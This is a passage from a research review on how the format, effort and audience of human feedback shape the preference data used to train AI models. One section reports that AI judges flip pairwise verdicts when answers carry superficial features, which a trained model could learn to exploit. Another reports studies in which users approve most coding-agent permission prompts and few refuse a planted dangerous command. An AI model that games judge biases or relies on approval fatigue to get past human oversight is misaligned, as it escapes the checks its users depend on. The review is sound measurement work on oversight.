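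Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. One reason they give is that annotators mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. With two annotators per item, however, a single careless answer can make an item look ambiguous, so the overlap would be small even if the format made no difference. Another reason is that removing the most disputed items raised self-agreement only from 60% to 62%. This suggests that a few confusing items did not cause most of the conflicts, but it doesn't rule out ordinary inconsistency across the remaining items.

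The table gives only modest support for a large mode effect. Switching channels produced no more reversals in one person than switching to another person did within a channel. The table also lacks retest reliability, which is how consistently a person answers the same question when asked again in the same channel. If the students would have repeated only 65% of their own choices a week later, a 60% match between ratings and choices would leave little disagreement for the channel to explain.

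*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest of this kind. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale with a midpoint, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, with 74% agreement when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Even if the 75 judgments were independent, sampling error alone would give a range of about 57% to 79%, which includes the 60% that Dsouza and Kovatchev found. The studies differ in people, answers and scoring, so the retest can't be used to subtract the noise from their result, but it does show that ordinary inconsistency could account for much of their result.

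Experts may be steadier. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and, after two days' rest, to compare the same paintings in pairs. Each specialist worked on one of three categories. On pairs that came up twice during the comparison phase, they repeated their verdict 78% to 93% of the time. As few as ten other pairs separated the repeats, however, so some specialists may have remembered their first answer. The paintings are not AI outputs, but the study is useful for its design, which keeps the people, the items and the qualities they judge the same in both channels. (Zhao and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues as having done this too, which is a mistake.)

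These specialists agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. All five in a category gave the same verdict on 42% of pairs, against 29% when the researchers derived the verdicts from ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage for comparisons. One possible reason for the difference is that the specialists used the rating scale very differently. Depending on the person, between 10% and 81% of scores were a 1 or a 5. Someone who mainly uses the ends of a scale will give many paintings the same score, which creates ties where a colleague's scores differ.

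### Seeing the answers together

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from Nvidia in which annotators rated two answers side by side. This should reduce conflicts between ratings and comparisons if evaluability is a main cause of them. The annotators scored each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose between the two on a scale with no tie. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the strength of the preference at 0.90.

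That correlation is too high to use as an estimate of one person's consistency. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which annotators disagreed most. The annotators had also just written down their scores, and may have picked the higher-scored answer to be consistent. The dataset therefore fits the evaluability account but is not a strong test of it.

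It is better evidence about ties. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, the pooled choices still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. One annotator's forced choice can be arbitrary, but arbitrary choices should often cancel out when averaged. A nurse who rates both ibuprofen answers 3 may therefore have a real preference that a five-point scale is too coarse to record, and a developer who converts her ratings into comparisons would lose that preference.

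Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test on machine translation in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, because they changed the viewing conditions and the task separately. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two without marking anything. Error marking gives each output its own score, as a rating does, but it is not quite a rating in this reference's sense because the score comes from the number and severity of the errors.

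Verdicts on individual passages agreed least between marking errors in one translation at a time and choosing between two translations side by side. These methods differ in both how the texts are shown and what people are asked to do. The two side-by-side methods, error marking and choice, agreed well with each other. They were also better at recognising translations of equal quality, so part of the disagreement is about ties. Seeing the texts side by side also made error marking more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both only 27% of the time when working on one text at a time, compared with 68% when they saw the texts side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Much of the apparent conflict of values between channels may therefore come from people noticing an error in one text and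 missing it in another.

All three methods gave stable overall rankings of the translation systems. Disagreements over single passages can average out in comparisons between systems, but the win rates for Alpaca show that they don't always.

### The same words in text and speech

Whether people read or hear an answer can also change how their ratings relate to their choices. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts, each with two chatbot answers, and used a speech program to make spoken versions of the answers. They randomly assigned participants to read or to listen, and analysed data from 94 of them. Participants read or heard the two answers one after the other, scored both on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number, and then chose one or declared a tie.

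Readers who declared a preference had scored the two answers 41.7 points apart on average, and listeners had scored them 27.9 points apart. When either group declared a tie, the gap was between three and four points. Each person gave both scores and a choice, so the link between scores and choices is within-person, but the comparison of reading with listening is between different people. The gaps don't measure how often someone scored one answer higher but chose the other.

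A developer who turns slider scores into comparisons has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie. A cutoff that works for text would label many of the listeners' real preferences as ties. In a follow-up on 30 of the prompts, a more expressive voice raised the average gap from 29.3 to 36.7 points, still below the 41.4 for text.

Broukhim and colleagues also averaged the scores of about nine people per answer in each medium. Readers and listeners gave the higher average to the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Nobody both read and listened, so this result does not show how often individuals would change their preference if they switched medium. The disagreement also includes the noise in the two separate averages.

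The reliability of those averages gives a rough idea of how much disagreement noise would cause. On a scale where 1 means no noise, Broukhim and colleagues estimate it at 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. Suppose that the medium made no difference at all, and that the gap between two answers were as reliable as the scores themselves. The readers' and listeners' gaps would then have a correlation of about r = √(0.74 × 0.81) ≈ 0.77. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the expected agreement on the winner is

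½ + arcsin(r)/π ≈ 78%

The observed 53% is far below this 78% benchmark, which is probably too high because some of the reliability comes from prompts where both answers are good or both are bad, and that doesn't help pick a winner. On the prompts where AI judges saw the least difference between the answers, one person's scores favored the same answer as the full panel in the same medium only about half the time. The most direct check would be to split the readers into two panels and count how often the panels agreed.

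Noise is unlikely to explain every change in winner, so the medium probably does affect which answer people favour on some prompts, though fewer than 47% of them. A statistical model that let the medium's effect vary from prompt to prompt fitted the scores significantly better than one that didn't (p < 0.001), even though neither medium shifted preferences in one direction overall. The winner also changed on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the self-contained ones.

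### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and the models' ratings and comparisons also often disagree. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs. (The paper's introduction swaps this figure with the 59.4% for people.) The two methods favored opposite outputs in only 8.9% of pairs, because the model gave both outputs the same rating in more than half of the pairs. Kappa was about 0.06, even lower than for the human groups.

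Later models' scores and choices agreed more often when the answers clearly differed in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) compared the direct scores and pairwise choices of 13 models. GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its choices on 78% of pairs when the answers came from six models of varying ability, but on only 42% when one model had written all the answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 69% and 33%.

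Feng and colleagues also asked each judge to compare every pair again with the order of the answers swapped, which tests whether its choices are stable. On the harder pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 75% of the time, far more often than its choices matched its scores. Unstable choices therefore can't explain most of the mismatch, although equal scores for similar answers may. GPT-5-Chat gave the same verdict only 56% of the time on these pairs, so the 42% match between its choices and scores is much weaker evidence about the effect of format.

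AI judges can be easier to sway when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers features that AI judges tend to like but that have no bearing on quality. The judges' pairwise choices flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. A model trained on pairwise AI judgments could therefore learn to win comparisons by adding such features. The result may not carry over to human annotators, who might get tired or hurry to finish, unlike an AI judge.

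## Satisficing: what people do when judging is hard work

An annotator who has to judge two hundred chatbot answers in an afternoon will probably read the last one less closely than the first. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick proposed the standard explanation in 1991. Working out the best answer can take a lot of effort, so some people satisfice, which means they settle for an answer that is good enough. They do this more when the task is difficult, and less when they are able and motivated.

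Krosnick distinguished weak satisficing from strong satisficing. In the weak form, people still search their memory and weigh what they find, but incompletely or with a bias, so their opinion still has some influence on the answer. The nurse might skim answer B, see that it is warm and well organised, and stop before asking what it leaves out. In the strong form, she skips the searching and weighing and gives B a 4 because she gave the last six answers a 4, so her opinion of B has no influence on the rating.

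### Shortcuts in each channel

Survey respondents who satisfice may choose the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give very different things nearly the same rating. Annotators have similar shortcuts. The table lists likely ones and their expected effects on data pooled from many people. These effects are predicted from the theory, not measured.

| Channel | Shortcut | Expected effect on pooled data |
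|---|---|---|
| Rating | Repeating a favourite score | More ties, smaller gaps between answers |
| Comparison | Picking the answer shown first | Weaker preferences, but no bias if the order is random |
| Comparison | Picking the longer answer | Bias towards length |
| Demonstration | Writing as little as possible | Bias towards short replies |
| Demonstration | Copying from a website or chatbot | Bias towards the source's content and style |
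| Language | Using stock phrases | Too much weight on general qualities, loss of specific reasons |

A shortcut averages out only if it has nothing to do with the content of the outputs. Suppose that a share s of comparisons come from a shortcut and the rest from careful reading. If careful readers pick answer A with probability q, and people using the shortcut pick it with probability g, then

P(A picked) = (1 − s)q + sg

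Suppose q is 0.7. If people who satisfice pick whichever answer comes first, and the developer randomises the order of the answers, g is 0.5. A's share moves towards 50% as s grows, but A still wins if enough people vote. If they pick the longer answer instead, and B is longer, g is 0. B wins if more than 29% of the comparisons come from this shortcut, and collecting more votes makes the wrong result look more certain.

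Giving the same score repeatedly in ratings has an effect more like the random case. It shrinks the average gap between A and B without changing which is ahead, as long as the same people rate both. It can do more damage when a developer asks for several scores per answer, because an annotator who gives every quality a 4 makes accuracy and friendliness appear correlated. *Satisficing*, an early report from the General Social Survey in the United States, warns that satisficing can dramatically distort conclusions drawn from correlations.

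*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the replies. Longer replies scored higher, even though the researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from swaying people. Participants may have used length as a shortcut, or the longer replies may have contained more of what they wanted. The effect was modest, since length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

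Adding annotators won't fix satisficing in demonstrations. If half of a team writes two-sentence replies to finish sooner, the model learns that two sentences are often enough, and the developer can't easily tell this from a real preference for short replies. Copying is also hard to prevent, although Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from using a language model to write their survey answers.

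In language feedback, "clear and helpful" could describe either of the nurse's two answers. A developer who counts such phrases will conclude that people value clarity and may never learn about the black stools. A fluent explanation doesn't prove that someone read carefully either, because people sometimes justify a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

It isn't obvious which channel leads to the most satisficing. Demonstrations take the most work, but a blank page makes it harder to submit something without thinking. A comparison requires reading two texts instead of one, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating a reply on a slider takes more thought than ranking replies, and that this adds noise to a person's scores.

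### One labelling task in five layouts

How much effort a task takes also depends on its layout on the screen. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to the five layouts of the tweet-labelling form described earlier. Everyone read the same definitions and labelled up to 50 tweets. The same 3,000 tweets were used for every layout, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

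| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

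Satisficing could explain some of this. With both labels on one screen, an annotator can mark a tweet as offensive and move on without considering hate speech, and this layout produced the fewest labels of either kind. In the last two layouts, annotators went through all their tweets once for each label, and they used each label less when it came in the second pass. Tired annotators who say "no" by default would produce that pattern. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may be why their models had more trouble predicting offensive-language labels from the second pass, but they saw no such effect for hate speech.

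Other explanations also fit. Seeing both labels together may lead people to contrast them and decide that a tweet is offensive but not hateful, which takes more thought rather than less. An earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues is also evidence against a general rule about single screens. People marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both labels were on one screen, and 35.4% or 33.8% when the labels were on separate screens, depending on the order. Layout affected use of the offensive label in both studies, but in opposite directions.

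Kern and colleagues then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout, repeating the training ten times. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. Balanced accuracy on test labels from all five layouts combined ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on single-screen labels was the least accurate for offensive language, and its predictions differed more from those of the other four models than those four models' predictions differed from one another.

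However, models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the other layouts, perhaps because the effects of layout were too small or too irregular for BERT to learn. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, reward models tended to do better when people or an AI judged their selections in the format used for training.

All five layouts asked for the same yes-or-no labels, so the experiment shows that screen layout alone can move a result by almost seven points. It doesn't compare channels, but a developer who switches from ratings to comparisons usually changes the layout too, and part of any difference in results may come from that change.

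### Answers without an opinion

Someone who satisfices may have an opinion but not bother to work it out, while other people have no opinion, however hard they try. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this second possibility in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between interviews months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

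Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer a less drastic explanation for unstable answers. They argue that most people answer political questions from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads at that moment. Someone with several conflicting thoughts about a subject will then give different answers on different days, so unstable answers don't have to mean that a person has no thoughts about the subject.

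Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in PRISM. In their most striking case, a participant typed "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored that same reply 10, 50 and 100. They count this as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would justify such a range. Another participant gave 87 and 54 to one neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, since the reply can seem either balanced or evasive.

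To find these cases, Ghafouri and colleagues started with 683 pairs of similar items, each pair scored by the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs. Only 65 of these involved exactly the same reply, and different scores for even slightly different replies need not be inconsistent. Of those 65 pairs, 44 also involved the same model, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or inattention, and 1 as a real view that had not yet settled.

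Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these figures can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the study included only inconsistent cases. In about 80% of the 683 pairs they started with, the two scores differed by less than 15 points.

The classification also depended partly on the subject of the conversation. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other small talk were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers had already treated small talk as a sign of a non-attitude. A person can also have a stable view that a greeting is fine without knowing where "fine" belongs on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". That would be a problem with the response step, and a comparison might avoid it.

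The way PRISM collected its scores suggests further explanations. After the first turn, participants saw two replies from the same model, which could be identical. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that they scored both and then chose one to continue from. Their scores averaged 81.7 for chosen replies and 54.1 for the rest, a gap of about 28 points, but an AI judge scored the two groups only about 5 points apart. Participants may have noticed qualities that the judge missed, or they may have exaggerated the difference in their scores to mark the reply they preferred. Someone who did that with two identical replies would appear to have changed their mind.

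Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of those scores may come from people who never moved it. That would be strong satisficing, and we could not tell from those scores whether the people had an opinion.

### When inconsistency changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset is better suited to testing what averages out, because everyone in it judged the same items. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Some requests ask for nearly the same thing in different words.

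Two of these concern how to find weaknesses in an app by taking its software apart. About 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual swings cancelled. Two others ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person scored them 100 and 0, and here the averages differed too, at 79.6 and 64.7. More annotators would not remove that gap, because the wording shifted many people in the same direction. (It is also possible that people saw a real difference between the two requests.)

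The claim that inconsistent annotators change verdicts on harm uses a broader measure. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings

A low value means the person scored requests on the same theme alike. But Li and colleagues deliberately included requests of different severity, so scoring them alike is not necessarily good. Suppose one annotator gives five self-harm requests 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variances are 6 and 800. If a random set of either person's ratings would have a variance of 1,000, their inconsistency scores are 0.006 and 0.8. The second annotator looks far less consistent, even if she would give exactly the same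 scores a week later.

Dividing by a person's usual variance corrects for someone who gives every request nearly the same score, but not for someone who scores everything in the serious themes near the top and harmless requests near the bottom. Such a person will have a high average harm rating and also look consistent. This could explain much of why the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings (r = −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that unstable judgments are more permissive, but it could equally mean that the permissive annotators were drawing finer distinctions.

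The headline figure of 18.6% flipped verdicts appears to combine two comparisons. The researchers split people at the median inconsistency score, repeatedly drew panels of five, and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped when panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. The total is 28, or 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half alone probably changed about 11% of verdicts.

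Similarly, the 13-point change in average ratings is the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Some verdicts would flip no matter which people the researchers removed, because PluriHarms concentrates on borderline requests. If 55% of all annotators consider a request harmful, a random panel of five will reach the same majority verdict only 59% of the time. Repeated draws reduce this problem, but a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 flips are related to consistency.

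Ghafouri and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation for all of these results, that people weren't paying attention. They found that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items. Inconsistency also varies with wording and subject matter, which random clicking would not explain. Age, education, income and politics predicted almost none of it, so it is hard to attribute to any particular group.

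This is a good reply to the idea that a few careless people spoiled the data, but it doesn't rule out satisficing. Attention checks catch people who aren't reading at all, but someone who skims can pass them. Krosnick's theory also predicts that effort will vary with the subject, because a technical question about reactors is hard to judge and a greeting gives little reason to try. Paying some annotators more or giving them fewer items could help separate the explanations. Either change should reduce satisficing, but would have less effect on people who have no opinion to report, unless the extra effort led them to form one.

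### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents that write software can ask their users for permission before running a command or changing a file. The user's reply amounts to a two-point rating of the proposed action. Denying takes more effort than approving, because it interrupts the work and may mean finding another way. If users satisfice here, they will mostly err by approving actions they should have denied.

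Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts, and attributes their loss of close attention to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the same agent presented for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting one may just be a way of asking for changes.

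A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. OpenAI has a separate AI agent that reviews its coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this reviewer approves around 99% of them, and it has no reason to get bored. Most requests may simply be safe. To see what the rate leaves open, let b be the share of requests that a user ought to deny, c the share of those that the user catches, and f the share of acceptable requests denied by mistake. Then

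denial rate = bc + (1 − b)f

If users never deny a good request, a 3% denial rate could mean that 3% of requests were bad and users caught them all, or that 22% were bad and users caught 13.6% of them. In any case, users stopped at most 3% of the actions they were asked to approve. The rate also covers only the requests that still reach them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so many of the actions they were most willing to approve without checking no longer appear in the figures.

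To measure c, researchers need requests they know are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so in most cases the prompt contained enough information to recognise the danger. Anthropic published these results to support making that check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users and may have refused the command less often than people protecting their own code would.

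The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, and it fits Krosnick's theory well, but the testers who clicked through fastest may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

A developer who used these clicks as training data would have labeled about 86% of the dangerous commands as acceptable. Having several people review each command would not help much if most approved out of habit, because the majority would still approve. Denials are probably better evidence of what users want, since a user who only wants to get back to work has little reason to click "deny".

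## Social desirability and the wish to teach the machine

Even a careful annotator may change her answer because of who will see it. Survey researchers study this mainly as social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), a study of survey questions about race, proposes that the bias occurs only when the person wants approval, the answer is not private, and the person has a clear idea of which answer others approve of.

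Approval is only one of the motives an audience can give an annotator. The nurse may soften her critique of answer B so that a colleague won't think her harsh. She may choose the longer answer to please the company, because she believes it likes long answers and she wants more work from it. Or she may prefer the short answer for herself but choose the one that sends everybody to a doctor, to teach the system how to behave, because thousands of patients may get the same advice from the finished model.

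These motives should respond to different changes in a rater's situation. Anonymity should remove her wish to look good. Her wish to please an employer should weaken only if the company also can't link her answers to her pay. Her wish to teach should remain even under complete anonymity, but disappear if she believes that nobody will train a model on her answers.

### What an interviewer changes

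Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) describes one of the clearest experiments on the effect of a human listener. In the summer of 2014, Pew randomly assigned members of a web survey panel to a telephone interview or the usual web form. In all, 3,003 people answered 60 questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62% | 44% |
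| Very satisfied with social life | 43% | 29% |
| Gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Talks with neighbours at least a few times a week | 58% | 47% |
| Very unfavourable opinion of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% |
| Lacked money for food at some point in the past year | 20% | 28% |
| Volunteered in the past year | 61% | 58% |
| Emailed or texted a friend or relative yesterday | 79% | 79% |

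The mean difference over the 60 questions was 5.5 percentage points. That figure is somewhat inflated, because for each question Pew compared either a commonly reported answer or the answer with the widest gap. Two groups of 1,500 people would also differ by a point or two by chance. On 28 of the questions the gap was under five points, and most of those gaps could be due to chance.

Pew could connect most of the larger gaps to social desirability, but the theory predicts less well where gaps will appear. Telephone respondents were no more likely to say that they were happy, that religion was very important to them, or that they had called a friend the day before. The theory does not easily explain why someone would exaggerate their satisfaction with their family to an interviewer but not their happiness.

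The direction of the effect also depended on the respondent's race. Among white respondents, 50% told a telephone interviewer that black people face a lot of discrimination, and 37% said so on the web. Among black respondents, the figures were 71% and 86%. The gap between the two groups was therefore 21 points on the telephone and 49 on the web. Pew suggests that black respondents moderated their answers to keep the conversation comfortable, while white respondents may have wanted to appear sympathetic. In the whole sample, the figure was 54% on the telephone and 44% on the web. Subtracting this 10-point difference from every group's telephone figure would move black respondents from 71% to 61%, further from their web figure of 86%.

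Telephone respondents also gave fewer harsh scores. When Pew asked people to rate the Democratic leaders in Congress from 0 to 100, 32% of telephone respondents gave 33 or less, compared with 39% of web respondents, and more telephone respondents chose a number near the middle. An annotator whose supervisor sees her scores may avoid the bottom of a five-point scale in the same way. Even if she had read every answer closely, her data would then look much like that of someone who satisfices by repeating a safe score.

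Random assignment did not entirely remove selection, because people could still decline to take part. Panel members who had responded regularly before were more likely to answer if Pew had assigned them to the web. As a result, 40% of the web group were frequent users of social media, compared with 30% of the telephone group. Among daily internet users, the web group was 8 percentage points more likely to report being online constantly. When Pew compared people with similar social media habits, the gap fell to 5 points, so differences in who responded probably accounted for roughly 3 of the 8 points.

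### Checking answers against records

A gap between two modes doesn't show which answers are true. If 28% of Pew's respondents had lacked money for food, as the web figure implies, then more than a quarter of them hid it from the interviewer. If the true figure was 20%, then a tenth of everyone else falsely reported this hardship on the web. The first explanation seems more likely, since people gain little by inventing hunger in a survey, but Pew had no way to check.

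In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) checked survey answers against university records. They randomly assigned recent graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, and asked about creditable and embarrassing parts of their time as students. Graduates admitted more on the web than to an interviewer, and their answers were also more accurate. The automated telephone system came in between, so removing the human listener may account for part of the web's advantage but probably not all of it. The graduates' records also affected which questions they found sensitive.

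This result supports trusting the more private channel when people report embarrassing facts about themselves. It is weaker support for trusting a private judgment of an AI answer, because no record shows whether answer B is too long or how kind it sounds, the way a university's records show who failed a course. A developer can check the nurse's claim that black stools are a sign of bleeding, but has no similar way to check her view that a curt reply is acceptable in an emergency.

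### When people know that their choices train an AI

The wish to teach rarely comes up in ordinary surveys, because pollsters don't use the answers to build a machine that imitates the respondents. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied it with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection neither gets anything, so turning down a low offer costs money. In five experiments, people rejected more unfair offers if they had been told that their choices would train an AI to make offers than if they had been told nothing about training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

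The same team had already found the effect in two experiments, which *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes in more detail. People responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person. In the first experiment, 110 people learned that they would train an AI and meet it in a later session, while 103 played without any mention of training. The group told about training rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01) but accepted larger ones just as often.

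Self-interest could explain this result, since a fairer AI would pay the participants more when they met it. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told some people that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. These people rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI they would meet themselves, and both groups rejected more than people who had not been told about any AI training. Rejections depended on how the researchers would use the responses, and did not differ by whether the offer came from an AI or a person.

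Participants in these two experiments lost very little money by rejecting unfair offers. Only one of the 24 rounds counted towards a bonus, and the bonus was 5% of that round's winnings, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 0.6 cents on average. People might accept more unfair offers if the stakes were higher, as earlier studies have found. Annotators, however, usually give up nothing by choosing the answer they want the model to learn.

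The design also leaves the motive unclear. In every round the training group saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train an AI, and the other group saw neither. The picture may have made some people feel watched and want to look fair. The team also tried a version in which nobody in the study would ever meet the trained AI. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports that the results were remarkably similar. People were still willing to give up money when the training couldn't affect any later player, which counts against the idea that they were calculating how to improve the AI's behaviour.

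In later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) set fairness against profit. They told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they themselves or others would make in a later session. Participants who expected to make those proposals could earn the most by accepting low offers now, so that the AI would learn to accept them too. People rejected the unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberate planning. The "wish to teach" may therefore arise partly because hearing that a machine will copy them reminds people of social norms about how to behave.

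People can also want to teach a machine to behave badly. In 2016 Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

In the 2024 study, Treiman and colleagues invited people to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept rejecting more unfair offers. The researchers interpret this as a habit, but playing the first time might also have convinced people that low offers are unacceptable, or they might have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. A shift that persists like this is no longer purely a mode effect, because the person may have changed as well as the answer. It also means a developer can't recover an experienced annotator's original preferences simply by telling her that the next questionnaire is not for training.

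### Who reads the notice

Many people are told that they supply training data only in a privacy notice. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested in *Opting In?* whether such notices change behaviour, again with the ultimatum game. In the first experiment, they varied whether people could refuse to let their choices be used for training, and whether people could read how those choices would train an AI for future participants. Most people agreed to the training, and most chose not to read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing of the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers.

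Because people chose whether to read, this comparison does not prove that reading changed anyone's behaviour. People who care about fairness may be more likely both to read about the AI and to turn down a low offer, in which case the difference would come from selection. The second experiment compared brief and detailed notices and found similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour. This suggests that extra detail adds little, but it doesn't rule out selection in the first experiment. Better evidence that information can change behaviour comes from the 2023 experiments, in which people were randomly assigned to hear about the training or not, and a reminder appeared in every round.

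Under either explanation, the developer ends up with a mixed dataset. Suppose that a fifth of a chatbot's users have read how the company uses their thumbs up and thumbs down, and that these users are 15 percentage points more likely than the others to mark down a flattering reply. They would raise the overall rate of thumbs down on flattering replies by only three points, which is easy to overlook. Paid annotators, by contrast, usually know what their work is for. If they judge flattery more harshly than the public does, that may be partly because they know they are training a model.

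### An AI as the audience

Researchers can now replace a human interviewer with a chatbot, which changes the audience for participants' answers. The economist Xavier Jaravel and colleagues tried this with French voters, among others, then asked participants which kind of interviewer they would prefer next time. Half preferred an AI, about 15% preferred a human and about 35% didn't mind, according to Fast Company Middle East. Jaravel thinks people felt the AI would not judge them. These figures indicate how comfortable participants felt but don't measure how much they disclosed.

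Longer answers aren't always franker. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) reports that people in a study of political interviews gave chatbots richer answers than traditional surveys obtain, but that explaining their reasoning also seemed to polarise their opinions slightly. The interview may have produced some of the opinions they expressed at the end. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), chatbots sorted people's answers into categories during a web survey. They slightly overcounted some categories because respondents tended to go along with the chatbot's suggestion, so people can be agreeable towards a machine too.

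Causal Map (2026), a software vendor, warns that less social pressure does not guarantee more truthful answers, because people may say what they think the algorithm rewards or the organisation wants. It points to a 2025 hiring study in which answers showed less social desirability bias but were also worse at predicting what the employer wanted to know. Treiman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to cheat in a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine rather than a person. People may find it easier to lie for money, as well as to admit a failure, when no human is listening.

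People's decisions also depend on what they think the AI is doing. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports that participants who believed their opponent in the ultimatum game was an AI made more economically rational decisions. For someone responding to offers, that means being more willing to accept a low one. People who believed that an AI was learning from them became less willing to accept low offers.

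### Which channels are most exposed

These findings suggest that an audience will affect a channel most when the answer identifies its author, when the author has room to shape it, and when she knows that it will train a model. Demonstrations by hired experts usually meet all three conditions. The nurse's reply to the patient shows how much she knows and how she treats people, and she writes it for a model to imitate. She may change it to make the lesson clearer. Written feedback comes close to meeting all three, especially when it states a general principle, because that puts her on record as holding a value.

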